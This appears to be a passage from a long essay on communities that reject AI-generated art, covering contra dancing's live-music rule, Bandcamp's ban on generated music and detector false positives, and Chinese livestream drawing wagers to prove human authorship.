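In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits explained why people playing a game would refuse a tool that gives the same result with less effort. He argued that playing a game means accepting obstacles one could avoid, because the activity would not exist without them. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a less efficient method because she wants to play golf.

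A ban on recorded music is like a rule of golf in this respect, so efficiency is a poor argument against it. In a January 2025 discussion of AI on a callers' mailing list, *Unifying contra dance formats with AI* (Hoffman, 2025), Louise Siddons wrote that nothing about contra dancing needs to be more efficient.

Suits also imagined a utopia in which machines do all the useful work and people have only games left to play. His main character, the Grasshopper, fears that most people would find this life pointless because they want to be useful. The live-music rule partly answers this worry. Because the group refuses recordings, the dance can't begin without a fiddler, so she is useful to everyone in the hall even though a loudspeaker could replace her. The rule creates the need for her, just as the rules of a sport create the need for a goalkeeper, and few goalkeepers seem bothered that their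 usefulness depends on rules.

Nguyen (2020), in *The Arts of Action*, extends this idea from games to other activities. He contrasts object arts, in which people appreciate a work that exists apart from them, with process arts, in which someone designs a thing or a practice that shapes what people do, and they appreciate the beauty of their own actions. In social tango, for example, the partners improvise for each other and not for an audience. In another example, which Nguyen takes from the food writer John Thorne, a cook who follows a good recipe exactly may produce a better dinner, but cooking more freely gives her a richer experience of her own choices. Similarly, a songwriter who types a prompt might get a better song but miss some of the experience of making her own choices.

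This supports the idea of process value, but more strongly for the dancing than for the live band. Nguyen counts musical performances among the object arts, along with paintings and novels. On his account, a contra dancer enjoys her own graceful turn, and a good recording might prompt that turn as well as a fiddler would. The case for a live band then depends on the players' pleasure and their exchange with the dancers.

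Many dancers probably care less about the band than Kaufman does, and keep to the rule because it comes with the dance. The blogger Ben Kuhn says contra dancing would be a surprisingly big part of his life if AI meant that nobody needed to work, because it is physically joyful, connects him to other people and becomes fun quickly. Dancing to recorded music could offer all of that. Jamison surveyed 57 contra dancers about their motives, and 76 per cent gave a social reason, 47 per cent mentioned exercise and 34 per cent mentioned the music. His respondents were volunteers from the internet, and a dancer who didn't mention the music may still love it.

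### A model of when the rule holds

A rule that many members only mildly support can still last if each of them expects the others to follow it. A simple coordination model shows how. Imagine a circle of amateur songwriters who have agreed not to use AI. Writing by hand is more rewarding when others do it too, because members can swap techniques and appreciate one another's effort. If *m* is the share of members who keep the norm and *b* is what keeping it is worth when everyone does, then keeping it is worth *b* × *m* to each member. Using AI is worth a fixed amount, *g*, whatever the others do. A member does better by keeping the norm if:

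*m* > *g* ÷ *b*

With invented values of 10 for *b* and 4 for *g*, the threshold is 40 per cent:

| Share who keep the norm | Worth of keeping it | Worth of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 |

If 60 per cent keep the norm, the others have a reason to join them, and the share rises towards 100 per cent. If only 20 per cent keep it, those members have a reason to give it up, and the share falls towards zero. Both outcomes are stable, but every member is better off in the first, getting 10 instead of 4.

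Penalties lower the threshold. If a member who uses AI has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and loses 10 if caught, the expected penalty is 2. Using AI is then worth only 2 to her, and the norm holds above 20 per cent. Better AI raises the threshold. If *g* rises from 4 to 7 and there is no penalty, the norm holds only above 70 per cent, and a circle that was safe at 60 per cent will collapse. If *g* exceeds 10, the norm fails even if everyone keeps it at first.

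Hume's article describes something like the two stable outcomes. In 1999, English country dancers in America almost always had live music, while many clubs in England used only recordings. Admission cost no more in America. Hume thinks the difference was largely due to attitude, and calls the English attitude a self-fulfilling prophecy. A club that believes there are no suitable musicians nearby doesn't look for any, so local players never learn to accompany dancing. He offers no figures, and the two countries may differ in other ways, but the style of dancing was the same.

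In the model, temporary help can have a permanent effect. If it lifts a group from 30 to 50 per cent, the norm can then sustain itself. Turner's patience about the rent in Greenfield may have worked this way. Hume recommends that clubs without a band start similarly, with new musicians playing for only one or two dances an evening.

The model also leaves out differences among real members. Hume would rather dance to one reasonably good accordionist than to the best recorded band, so he would presumably follow the norm even if almost no one else did. A few people like him can get a group started when the model predicts it should fail.

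### Rules about work that nobody sees

Everyone at a dance can see whether there is a fiddler on the stage, but a songwriter's circle can't see how she made the file she sends them. This changes the model, because a member who secretly uses AI gains 4 and may still enjoy the others' company and respect. If she loses nothing by cheating, she is better off doing it however many others are honest. The expected penalty must be more than 4 to stop her, so if she has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty itself must be more than 20.

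Her own enjoyment may keep her from secretly using AI, though. Suppose 6 of the 10 points come from writing songs herself among other people who do the same, and the other 4 from belonging to the circle. An honest member gets 10*m*, while a secret AI user gets 4*m* + 4. Honesty is better if 6*m* is more than 4, so more than two-thirds of the members have to be honest. A group has less policing to do when more of the value comes from making the art. This fits Suits's view that a cheat isn't playing the game. But someone who joined mainly for praise or commissions has much less to lose by cheating. Bandcamp, which deletes generated music, and the Chinese commission circles that make artists draw live both have to deal with such people.

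The live music rule covers who plays at a contra dance, but not who wrote the music. About 90 per cent of the dances that Kaynor calls are recent compositions, according to Ham, and Kaynor and other fiddlers also write new tunes. A composer could take a melody from an AI generator, and the dancers wouldn't know. Records never posed this problem, because they could replace a band for an evening but couldn't write new tunes. Live dance music could therefore survive while much of its new repertoire came from AI. Some dancers would regard that as a defeat, and others wouldn't mind as long as their friends were playing.

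### Players without a profession

Contra bands have survived, but they offer little to musicians who want to earn a living. In the early 1980s, a hundred dancers paying $2 each would have brought in only $200, to cover the hall as well as the musicians. American musicians had gone on strike over recordings in 1942, and a folk revival thirty years later could not replace the jobs that dance bands had lost to records.

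Musicians can still earn some extra money by playing live. Kaynor told Dart that people will pay a musician as much for one night as for a cassette they could play every night, partly because they want a personal experience with the players. This fits the idea that people will pay for contact with a maker, which the experiments on human authorship largely did not test. But only musicians who are in the room can earn this money, and each can play only one dance at a time.

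Defenders of amateur art often don't address professionals' worries about income. Robin James argues in *Here's what worries about AI surpassing human musical creativity get wrong* (2023) that millions of amateurs play because they enjoy the music and the company. The home-recording program GarageBand changed how they make music but didn't stop them liking it, and she expects the same of AI. She is probably right about amateurs. *Connective Creativity* (Choi-Fitzpatrick and Hoople, 2024), based on interviews with twenty collaborative artists and over 1,000 hours of observation, concludes that working in groups builds community and shelters artists from the market. That shelter gives artists room to experiment, but they still need an income.

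### How beginners become good

If professionals disappear, amateurs may lose their teachers and the standard they aim for. Requarth, in *Why Suno Won't Produce the Next Charlie Parker*, argues that great music depends more on mentors, fellow players and years of practice than on new tools. His main modern example is Kansas City in the 1930s, where Charlie Parker learned harmony from a local guitarist and a drummer at a jam session threw down a cymbal to make him stop playing. Requarth picks scenes that succeeded, so he can't show how many others had the same conditions and produced nobody of note. Kansas City's clubs also gave dozens of bands regular work, so the city is a poor model for a scene without money.

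Contra dancing is better evidence that a scene can train good players cheaply. In *Embracing Amateurs to Get Experts*, Kaufman describes how Enid Cocke, president of the Lloyd Shaw Foundation, changed her mind about live music. The foundation, a dance organisation, had long used recordings. Cocke defended them in 1985 because she had been to dances where inexpert musicians with few tunes spoiled the evening. By 1988 two experienced musicians, Glen and Judi Morningstar, had taught volunteers at one of the foundation's events to play for dancers. Cocke had played in the band and was much keener on live music. In 1992 she wrote that there seemed to be plenty of competent dance musicians.

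Kaufman concludes that the weak bands she disliked were probably a necessary stage, because musicians learn to play for dancers only by doing it. That is plausible, though three letters from one person can't prove it, and the Morningstars' teaching clearly helped too. Ham gives a similar example, Lissa Schneckenburger, who sat in with a dance orchestra in Maine when she was eight and is now an accomplished fiddler and composer.

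Callers also learn through work that a machine could do for them. In the mailing-list thread, Siddons warned that shortcuts in planning an evening would harm the caller's development even if the dancers didn't notice. Erik Hoffman added that the late Larry Jennings had printed dances in unfamiliar abbreviations so that callers would have to think each one through as they copied it out.

Recordings have replaced musicians, but they have also helped train them. Parker memorised Lester Young's solos from records, and Ham reports that the Canadian fiddler and radio host Don Messer strongly influenced fiddling in the north-eastern United States. A music generator could give a lone fiddler a band to practise with at any speed. But she would still need a group willing to dance while she made mistakes, and the dancers would give up more by letting her play as generated music improved.

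Live music doesn't guarantee this kind of patience. The weekly dance that Jamison helped to start in Asheville, North Carolina, in 1982 was also a place for local musicians to play together or just spend time. By 2004 contra bands with rehearsed arrangements had replaced most of the old-time string bands, and he thought the dancers had become more like consumers. Beginners annoyed the experienced dancers, who avoided them as partners. Jamison admits he is a disappointed square dance caller, but his account is a warning for Kaufman that a dance can obey the live-music rule after many of its local musicians have stopped coming.

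### People who would rather have the recording

Some dancers want the best music available. After Hume's article appeared, a club caller wrote to him anonymously to avoid upsetting the club's musicians, who played some tunes so badly that the caller had to leave out the dances that went with them. The leading player was getting worse through age and illness, and nobody could tell him so. For this caller, an occasional evening with recordings was "an absolute joy". Hume sympathised, and admitted that some musicians will never get any better. Cocke made a more cheerful case for recordings in a 1985 letter, because they let people at the foundation's dance weeks dance to fine Scottish, English and French-Canadian music.

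Kaufman answers that different communities can make different choices. This works well in a large city. Jamison reports that new old-time square dances had started in Denver, Seattle and Portland, separately from the contra dances, and he suspected both groups might be happier apart.

A small town may not have enough dancers for two groups. Suppose a hall needs 50 dancers to cover its costs, and 70 people in the town like to dance: 40 prefer a live band and 30 prefer recordings. Neither group is large enough to cover the costs alone. If the 40 insist on a band, the live-music rule will last only as long as at least 10 of the others would rather dance to mediocre musicians than stay at home.

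## Bandcamp's ban on generated music

Bandcamp is an online shop where musicians sell recordings and merchandise directly to listeners. On 13 January 2026 it banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", and any use of AI to impersonate other artists or imitate their styles. Bandcamp can't watch musicians perform, as a dance hall can, and has only the recording to judge by. It therefore asked users to report music that seemed to rely heavily on generative AI, and reserved the right to remove music "on suspicion", according to the music technology site CDM.

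Bandcamp defends the ban in terms of process value. *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that general manager Dan Melnick compared people who type a prompt and call themselves musicians to someone who drives 26.2 miles and claims to be a marathon runner. Suits would have agreed that the driver isn't a marathon runner. But Bandcamp can't watch musicians compose the way marathon officials can watch runners.

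### Four tracks under the rule

| Track | Likely result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording with AI mastering | Allowed | Very little |
| Human song with a generated drum part | Unclear | What counts as a "substantial part" |
| Human lyrics over a generated song | Banned | Whether a human could re-record it |
| Fully generated song | Banned | Whether heavy editing could change this |

Tom Shear of the electronic act Assemblage 23 uses automatic mastering software to test his mixes, but he told the music magazine Side-Line that he was very happy about the ban. Mastering is the final adjustment of a recording's loudness and tone, so the software only alters sound that already exists.

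The drum part is harder to judge. It may play throughout the track but be only one of eight instruments. Listeners might hardly miss it in a folk ballad, but in techno it could be most of the track. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) interprets the policy as leaving room for musicians who use AI tools, which would favour allowing the drums. CDM points out that Bandcamp hasn't defined "generative AI" either. Musicians have long sold music there composed by chance procedures or with neural networks they trained themselves, and the latest version of Vocaloid, a popular singing synthesiser, uses machine learning.

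The third track fails despite its human-written lyrics because the rule covers music and audio, not lyrics. Something similar happened to the singer Boy George, who had said he used AI on "We Will Dance Again", his song about the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel. *Boy George criticises Bandcamp for removing pro-Israel song from platform* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bandcamp removed the song and, by the singer's account, his whole profile. Bandcamp said it removed the song because of AI, not because of its subject. Boy George told fans they would have to wait until he recorded the song, which suggests that AI had generated much of the performance.

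In its statement on that case, Bandcamp said the ban covers music "created, composed, or generated" by AI. Taken literally, "composed" would exclude a live band's recording of a tune that AI wrote, while the January wording arguably allowed such a recording. If Boy George wrote the tune himself, his new recording should be acceptable under either wording.

Other companies have different rules. 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026) reports that Believe, which owns the music distributor TuneCore, announced in April that it would block music made with unlicensed generators, even if AI did only part of the work. Under that policy, the generated drum part might be blocked, while a fully generated song from a licensed model might be allowed.

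### Removals and disputed cases

Within days of the announcement, musicians complained that Bandcamp had deleted their accounts. Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban* (2026) lists ten cases, mostly from musicians' own posts. Several cases include no reason for the removal. In the case of *Undone*, an album by the German project A Shrine To Failure, there is no proof that Bandcamp was responsible.

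The best-documented dispute concerns Moonvampire, an act from Kazakhstan that makes darkwave, a gloomy kind of electronic music. A Reddit user reported it to Bandcamp, citing its AI-looking material and how fast it released music. Bandcamp replied that it had reviewed the content, found a violation and removed it. Yet volunteers on Reddit's goth forum, who keep a list of suspected AI music, had listed Moonvampire for its artwork, which Bandcamp's ban doesn't mention, and called the music "debatable".

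The musician denied ever using AI in music, and said the most popular tracks combined beats from online marketplaces with original vocals. Screenshots of the projects persuaded few sceptics, because they showed little more than imported audio files. Deezer had also flagged the act for AI use. Both sides may be right, since someone can buy a generated beat without knowing it. A musician can vouch only for their own part of the work, as was the case for Mia Ballard with *Shy Girl*.

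Some of the musicians who lost their albums had never hidden their use of AI. Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* reports that one, posting as Fuzzy Cracklins, had labelled the albums as AI-generated and complained that Bandcamp deleted them without notice. Boy George had also been open about AI. The ban is easiest to enforce against people who admit to using AI, which gives other sellers a good reason to hide it.

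Side-Line called for a visible appeals process with clear standards of evidence. Bandcamp may now be less able to build one, because it laid off more engineers in the summer, according to Houghton (2026) in *New Bandcamp Layoffs*.

### Why a shop has more to lose

A generated song costs a streaming service almost nothing as long as subscribers stay, because its royalties come out of other musicians' share. Deleting the song might annoy the few listeners who like it.

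Bandcamp earns a share of each sale. Its customers could stream much of the same music elsewhere, so many of them presumably buy to support the musician. If Bandcamp's share were 15%, ten sales of a $10 generated album would earn it $15. If one fan who spends $100 a year found out the album was generated and left the site, Bandcamp would lose the same amount within a year.

The ban probably cost Bandcamp little. Fraudsters earn nothing there by having bots play their songs, and one who bought his own albums would get back less than he paid. CDM never expected generated music to be as serious a problem on Bandcamp as on streaming services.

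Incentives don't fully explain who bans generated music, though. Tidal, a subscription service, had already stopped paying for generated songs when it announced in November 2026 that it would delete roughly 27 million tracks and block new uploads of wholly AI-created audio (Resnikoff, 2026, *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*). *Tidal to ban AI-generated music and remove more than 27 million tracks* (Morales, 2026) quotes Tidal's promise that musicians' work won't be "buried under tracks no one asked for". Spotify took the milder step of removing 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations without necessarily deleting them, according to an October report, *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026). Tidal is much smaller than Spotify, and a small service may gain more from a reputation for human music than it loses by having fewer songs.

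Musicians pay SubmitHub to have their songs considered by playlist curators and blogs. Hypebot's *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue* (2026) reports that the company plans to block tracks from its main promotion services if it judges them 85 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and that this will cost it 10 per cent of its revenue.

### How audio detectors work

A detector scores a song from its sound alone, without information about how it was made. Its developers train it on many human and generated recordings, and it learns which patterns are typical of each. Some of these patterns come from the way generators build audio. Generators usually expand a compressed code into a full sound wave in fixed steps, which can leave faint peaks at regular frequencies that listeners don't notice.

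These traces are good evidence when they survive, but changing the song's pitch or re-recording it from a loudspeaker may weaken them, and a new generator may leave different ones. A generated drum part mixed with seven instruments played by people is also harder to detect than a fully generated song.

Detectors can also flag human music as AI-generated. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that this happens most often with electronic music, particularly music with drum machines, synthetic sounds and altered vocals. Detectors have even flagged tracks from the 1980s, which predate modern generators.

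Bandcamp was selling music long before Suno existed, so it could easily test a detector on albums uploaded before 2020. Every song flagged as fully generated would be an error, and Bandcamp would learn how often the detector wrongly flags human music in each genre.

Musicians have already had to defend themselves against such errors. In April, TuneCore questioned whether the American metalcore band Zao, a customer for more than ten years, had used generative AI on a new record. Zao published its recording sessions, but at first couldn't reach a person at the company to explain. When TuneCore flagged a song by the Jamaican dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, he posted a video of the studio and the musicians who had played on it (Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026)).

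### Why a good detector can often be wrong

Suppose musicians upload 10,000 tracks, 5 per cent of them generated. A detector catches 95 per cent of generated tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. It then flags 475 of the 500 generated tracks and 95 of the 9,500 human ones:

95 ÷ (475 + 95) = 1/6

One flag in six is wrong, even though the detector correctly classifies nearly every human track. If half the uploads are generated, it wrongly flags 50 human tracks and correctly flags 4,750 generated ones, so about one flag in a hundred is wrong.

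The next table adds two less accurate methods. One is a detector that wrongly flags 10 per cent of human tracks, the rate that Bandcamp user David Harrington claimed in a complaint about the ban. The other is a listener who judges songs as accurately as the Astral Codex Ten readers judged pictures, catching 58 per cent of the generated songs and wrongly suspecting 37 per cent of the human ones.

| Method | Generated share of uploads | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
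|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 1% false alarms | 5% | 475 | 95 | 17% |
| Detector, 1% false alarms | 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| Detector, 10% false alarms | 5% | 475 | 950 | 67% |
| Detector, 10% false alarms | 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| Listener's guess | 5% | 290 | 3,515 | 92% |
| Listener's guess | 50% | 2,900 | 1,850 | 39% |

Removing music on a listener's guess would therefore take down much human-made music when most uploads are human. Real users probably report only the songs they strongly suspect, so their reports should be more accurate than these guesses, but listeners still make mistakes. The American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers to review his new version of a song he had first released in 2010. About 10 per cent of the responses mentioned AI, 凤凰网 reports, and some reviewers doubted that he had written the song.

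Bandcamp says its own team reviews users' reports. If the team ran the better detector on everything the listener flagged in the 5 per cent case, it would remove about 276 generated tracks and 35 human ones, so about one removal in nine would be an error. This assumes that the listener and the detector make unrelated mistakes, but both may well misjudge darkwave with a drum machine and heavily processed vocals.

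An average error rate also doesn't show whether the detector wrongly flags some musicians more often than others. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 uploads are electronic, and the detector wrongly flags 5.5 per cent of human electronic tracks but only 0.5 per cent of other human tracks. The overall rate is still 1 per cent, but electronic musicians get 52 of the 95 wrong flags, and about half of all flags on electronic tracks are wrong.

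The share of generated uploads on Bandcamp is probably well below Deezer's, which reaches about half at its peak, because mass uploads earn nothing on Bandcamp unless somebody buys them. If Bandcamp used a detector that works well on Deezer, a much larger share of the songs it flagged could therefore be human work. A successful ban raises that share further, because fewer people try to upload generated music. For the same reason, SubmitHub's "85 per cent likely" is reliable only if its detector accounts for how common generated songs are among SubmitHub's submissions.

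Even if only 1% of Tidal's 27 million deletions are wrong, 270,000 human tracks will disappear.

The companies that make these errors rarely suffer most of the harm. Universal Music Group sued the distributor DistroKid in September, accusing it of spreading infringing recordings and low-quality AI music, which DistroKid denies. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, describes an aggressive purge after the lawsuit in which some artists who say they are innocent lost their music. A distributor in this position may have to pay damages if it keeps an infringing track, but it loses at most one customer if it removes a track wrongly.

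### Radio and charts

A radio station or a chart can enforce a ban on generated music far more easily than Bandcamp can, because it deals with few songs. A station that plays a few hundred songs a week could ask for evidence of how each new one was made. In November 2025 iHeartMedia, the largest radio company in the United States, promised not to use AI-generated presenters or play AI music with synthetic singers presented as human. The pledge is narrower than Bandcamp's rule, as it apparently allows generated instrumentals and might allow singers who are openly artificial.

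In August 2026 the Australian record industry body ARIA decided to remove AI-generated tracks from its charts. Barnett (2026), in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*, notes that streaming services still carry the tracks and profit from them. ARIA needs to check only songs popular enough to reach a chart, so it can examine each one closely. An error also does less harm, because a wrongly excluded musician loses publicity but can still sell the song.

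### Labels or bans

Fuzzy Cracklins wanted Bandcamp to require labels instead, since fans of the albums knew they were generated and didn't mind. On this view, a ban takes music away from willing buyers without protecting anyone from deception. A mistaken label should also do less harm than a mistaken removal, because a shop can correct a label within minutes, but a band whose album disappears in its release week may never recover those sales. A seller who expects a label also has less reason to hide the use of AI than one who expects deletion. Shear supports the ban but would also welcome labels like the ingredient lists on food.

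These advantages shrink if the label itself reduces an artist's audience. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, complains that this has happened at Spotify, which by default no longer recommends artists with its AI Persona badge. A musician wrongly given the badge could then lose much of her audience, and a seller of generated music would again have a strong reason to lie.

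Many sellers may already be lying about their use of AI. In *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap*, Houghton (2026) reports that SubmitHub analysed a million tracks and found AI in 38 per cent, yet 31 per cent of creators denied using it. If the 31 per cent refers to the flagged tracks, that is about 118,000 denials. How many of them could be honest depends on the accuracy of SubmitHub's detector. If it catches 95 per cent of tracks with AI and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, only about 6,000 of the flagged tracks had no AI, so nearly all the denials were false. If it instead wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, about 67,000 had none, and more than half of the denials could be true.

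If sellers can't be trusted to label generated music, labels need a detector to enforce them, just as a ban does. The choice between labels and a ban then depends mainly on what customers want. Labels and a filter that hid generated music by default would serve someone who never wants to buy it almost as well as a ban. But Bandcamp would still take a commission on generated albums, which would be awkward for a company that tells musicians it is on their side. People who sell generated music can also go elsewhere, which is Kaufman's answer to dancers who prefer recordings. This answer becomes less convincing as Tidal and the distributors refuse generated music too.

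A ban on fully generated music seems reasonable for a shop like Bandcamp, with labels for doubtful cases such as the generated drum part. Removing music on suspicion is much harder to defend. Bandcamp could hide a suspected album, tell the musician why, and give her two weeks to reply and download her files before deleting anything. This would take little effort and would have addressed Fuzzy Cracklins's complaint about notice.

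Project files would not have settled the Moonvampire case, because they prove little when a musician works with bought beats, and someone could import generated parts into a project to make it look handmade. A video of the musicians at work, like Papa Michigan's, is stronger evidence, but people who record alone on a laptop seldom think to film themselves before anyone accuses them.

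## Live drawing tests in Chinese art commission circles

In one Chinese online community, an illustrator accused of using AI can respond by drawing a new picture on a livestream, and other members then vote on whether AI was used in the earlier one. They call this an AI duidu, from the Chinese word for a wager, because the artist and the accuser usually both put up money. 凤凰网's *23万一场的画师生死局，让几万人在线围观* (2026) reports more than forty of these tests in three months. The stake was usually 500 to 2,000 yuan (roughly $70 to $280), but in one test it was 230,000 yuan (more than $30,000).

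Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in the tests, found through posts on the social media platform Xiaohongshu. All were women aged 18 to 32. Eleven had accused an artist, five had acted as intermediaries, who hold the money, and three were artists who had been accused. Two people had been both accuser and intermediary. The study therefore describes the tests mostly from the side of those who start or run them.

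### What commissioners pay for

Commissioners in this circle order anime-style pictures, for a birthday or to use as an avatar, often of characters they invented. They are paying for the artist's time and care as well as contact with her, so they mainly object to being deceived about labour, for example by paying for twenty hours of drawing and getting twenty minutes of prompting. Some also worry that an artist will feed their character designs into a model without permission.

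One of the accused artists sympathised with such clients. She imagined a client who loves her new picture and posts it online, then hears from strangers that AI made it. The client can't draw and can't judge whether the strangers are right, so she feels cheated of her money and looks for a way to find out.

Members agree that passing off a generated picture as handmade is wrong, but they have no shared definition of AI use and disagree about generating ideas, tracing a generated image, using one as a pose reference, and automated brushes. Many consider whether human skill and judgement remain central to the work. Yet they can only vote yes or no. If an artist generates six poses, picks one and draws the whole picture by hand, two voters could agree on every fact and still vote differently. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes the same lack of nuance in other creative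 fields, where people may treat using a chatbot to think through an idea the same as generating the whole work.

### Accusation and terms

An accusation usually starts with details in a picture. One accuser posted publicly about a braided chain that broke off where it met a string of beads. Others cite extra fingers, contradictory lighting or a sudden change of style. A highly finished detail with no rough painting beneath it also looks suspicious in a layer file, which keeps the parts of a drawing separate.

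Most people who have doubts keep quiet, partly because they fear the artist's fans. If someone does speak up, what happens next often depends on the artist's reply, because a rude denial angers people. Either side can then propose a duidu, and accused artists do so surprisingly often.

The two sides agree on terms and choose an intermediary. The first tests involved no money. According to one intermediary, people added stakes later to keep artists from running off halfway and to give innocent artists some compensation. Each side now usually puts in two to three times the price of the commission, or 800 to 1,200 yuan for a 400-yuan portrait. Some artists propose a high stake to scare off challengers, and some accusers lower it to get the artist to agree.

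These arrangements are fragile. Some tests have no written agreement, and people have changed the rules the day before a stream, during it and after the result. One artist thought she would win if she finished the drawing by hand, and learned only after losing that this wasn't the rule. Intermediaries need no qualifications. One disappeared with the money, and interviewees said others had taken bribes or a percentage.

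### The livestream and the vote

The artist typically learns what to draw only after the stream begins, so she can't generate a picture in advance. The subject resembles the disputed picture in character, angle or style, which makes the two easy to compare. In stricter tests, one device streams the screen and another films her hands, tablet and desk. Some tests also limit screen brightness, because glare could hide a reference image underneath the drawing. Streams usually last two hours, though some have lasted all night. Audiences range from three people to several thousand.

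Voting is generally open only to recognised artists and experienced commissioners. Artists may have to show certification from a commission platform such as Mihuashi, and commissioners their payment records. Some tests give artists' votes more weight. Sina's *AI对赌直播* (2026) describes an intermediary who adopted this rule after artists and commissioners she knew did much better than some 40,000 passers-by on a quiz she gave on spotting AI. This anonymous digest is a weak source, and people who do well on such a quiz may not judge a livestream well.

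In one case, 202 people compared the disputed picture with the live drawing, first as a refined sketch and then as a finished piece, and 157 of them (78 per cent) voted that the artist had used AI. The accuser had posted the survey herself. In another case, in which each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 voters found against the artist.

These large majorities are less conclusive than they look because the voters do not judge independently. If each of 202 voters independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, by Condorcet's jury theorem. But these voters have watched the same performance and often read the same live chat, where an accuser or intermediary may have muted people who disagreed. If something they all saw is misleading, so that each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong more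 than 99 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, who found that online juries judged similar cases as consistently as individuals did, partly because discussion strengthened whatever opinion most jurors had at the start. Such a jury could be consistently wrong if most of its members started with the wrong opinion.

### Ten verdicts against artists

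The interviewees reported 20 outcomes, none of them a win for the artist: ten wins for the accuser, eight cancellations and two tests still in progress. One accuser guessed that artists had cleared themselves in "maybe ten or twenty" tests altogether. 凤凰网's figures also suggest that artists rarely win. It reports forty-odd tests in three months, or about 14 a month, and says the tests expose more than ten AI users a month.

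An intermediary explained the high loss rate by saying that people seldom challenge artists whose work looks fine. That is plausible, but artists would lose just as often if voters condemned almost everyone, whether or not they had used AI. Suppose artists lose 95 of 100 tests. Perhaps 95 of the artists had used AI and the voters made no mistakes. Or perhaps only 60 had used AI and voters condemn 95 per cent of artists regardless, in which case 38 of the 95 losers had not used it.

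The ten verdicts are also a small sample, and not a random one, because Shen and colleagues spoke to so few accused artists, and one who had cleared her name might not want to discuss it again. Even if the sample were random, artists could be winning as many as a quarter of all tests.

Above all, nobody knows which of the accused artists had really used AI. Researchers could measure the tests' accuracy by asking 40 artists to make one picture each, 20 by hand and 20 with AI, and then having all 40 draw on a livestream. Voters who didn't know which artists had used AI would judge them, and the researchers would count the mistakes. As with Bandcamp's detectors, the share of verdicts that are wrong in practice would also depend on how many of the accused had used AI.

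Accounts differ on how one well-known test ended. In October 2025 an artist known as Shuixing drew live after Xiaohongshu flagged a commissioned picture as possibly containing AI. Qian's *Prove You're Human* says that Shuixing completed a full illustration, the accuser remained unconvinced but gave no further evidence, and the bet ended unresolved. 凤凰网 reports that most onlookers believed the artist and that the intermediary quit after online abuse. In its account, a prominent illustrator then settled the matter by concluding that Shuixing had copied an AI picture, which suggests that the vote adds little if one expert's opinion can decide a test.

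### Skill and labour

The livestream shows whether an artist can now draw a certain kind of picture, but it doesn't prove that she drew the disputed one. It works best on people whose own drawing is much worse than the pictures they sell. One accuser thought ten minutes of sketching was enough in obvious cases.

A skilled artist who used AI to save time is much harder to catch, because she can produce similar work when challenged. She has still misled her client about the hours of labour, which this community says it cares about most. She could also trace a reference image that the camera doesn't show, and someone who can't draw at all could hire a stand-in. One interviewee found that she was negotiating with a spokesperson for another artist, who lived near an art academy.

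Honest artists can also fail these tests. An artist might have spent twenty hours over two weeks on the original but have only two hours to draw on the stream. Interviewees said that some artists avoid correcting a line because it might look suspicious, and that the format disrupts habits such as standing up or looking at references. In one test, the artist could take at most five minutes for a bathroom break. Another artist drew for four hours after a full day at work, while viewers mocked her early efforts. She lost with a drawing she called "somewhat unsatisfactory".

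### Why artists accept

Refusing a duidu looks like an admission of guilt, which may explain why artists who have used AI agree to one. Suppose the stake is 1,000 yuan each. Losing would also cost the artist 20,000 yuan in future commissions, and refusing would cost her 15,000. If she used AI and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, her expected loss from accepting is:

0.7 × 21,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 14,400 yuan

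This is slightly less than the cost of refusing, so the guilty artist takes the test. An honest artist with an 80 per cent chance of passing expects to lose 3,400 yuan, so she takes it too. But if she is so anxious that she would pay 12,000 yuan to avoid being on camera, her total expected cost rises to 15,400 yuan and she refuses, even though the guilty artist accepted. One accuser similarly said that a refusal can't be decisive because many artists are socially anxious.

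Shen and colleagues suggest that the wager discourages frivolous accusations, but the public criticism that losing accusers face is probably a better deterrent. The money would deter accusers if they often lost. An accuser who wins nine times out of ten with a stake of 1,000 yuan, however, makes an average profit of 800 yuan per test. Actual profits must be lower, because many tests collapse and some losers refuse to pay.

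### The harm of a false accusation

Artists who fail these tests may face blacklists, public warnings and lost commissions, and some lose their platform certification after mass complaints. Others open a new account. The punishment is therefore worst for artists who have spent years building a reputation under one name.

Cancelling a test doesn't necessarily protect the artist. People often treat withdrawal as indirect confirmation that the artist used AI. One interviewee's test was cancelled, but she faced so much online abuse that she went to the police, who opened an administrative case for insult. An accuser warned that many community members are minors and that a dispute could turn into a personal crisis. Shen and colleagues found that the community had few ways to restore the reputation of an artist it had wrongly accused.

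Artists elsewhere face false accusations too. Revoy (2026), in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI*, collects dozens of comments that question his handmade pictures and comics, even though he publishes time-lapse recordings. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that YouTube's detection software labelled animator Tiny Grandma's handmade stop-motion film as AI-generated.

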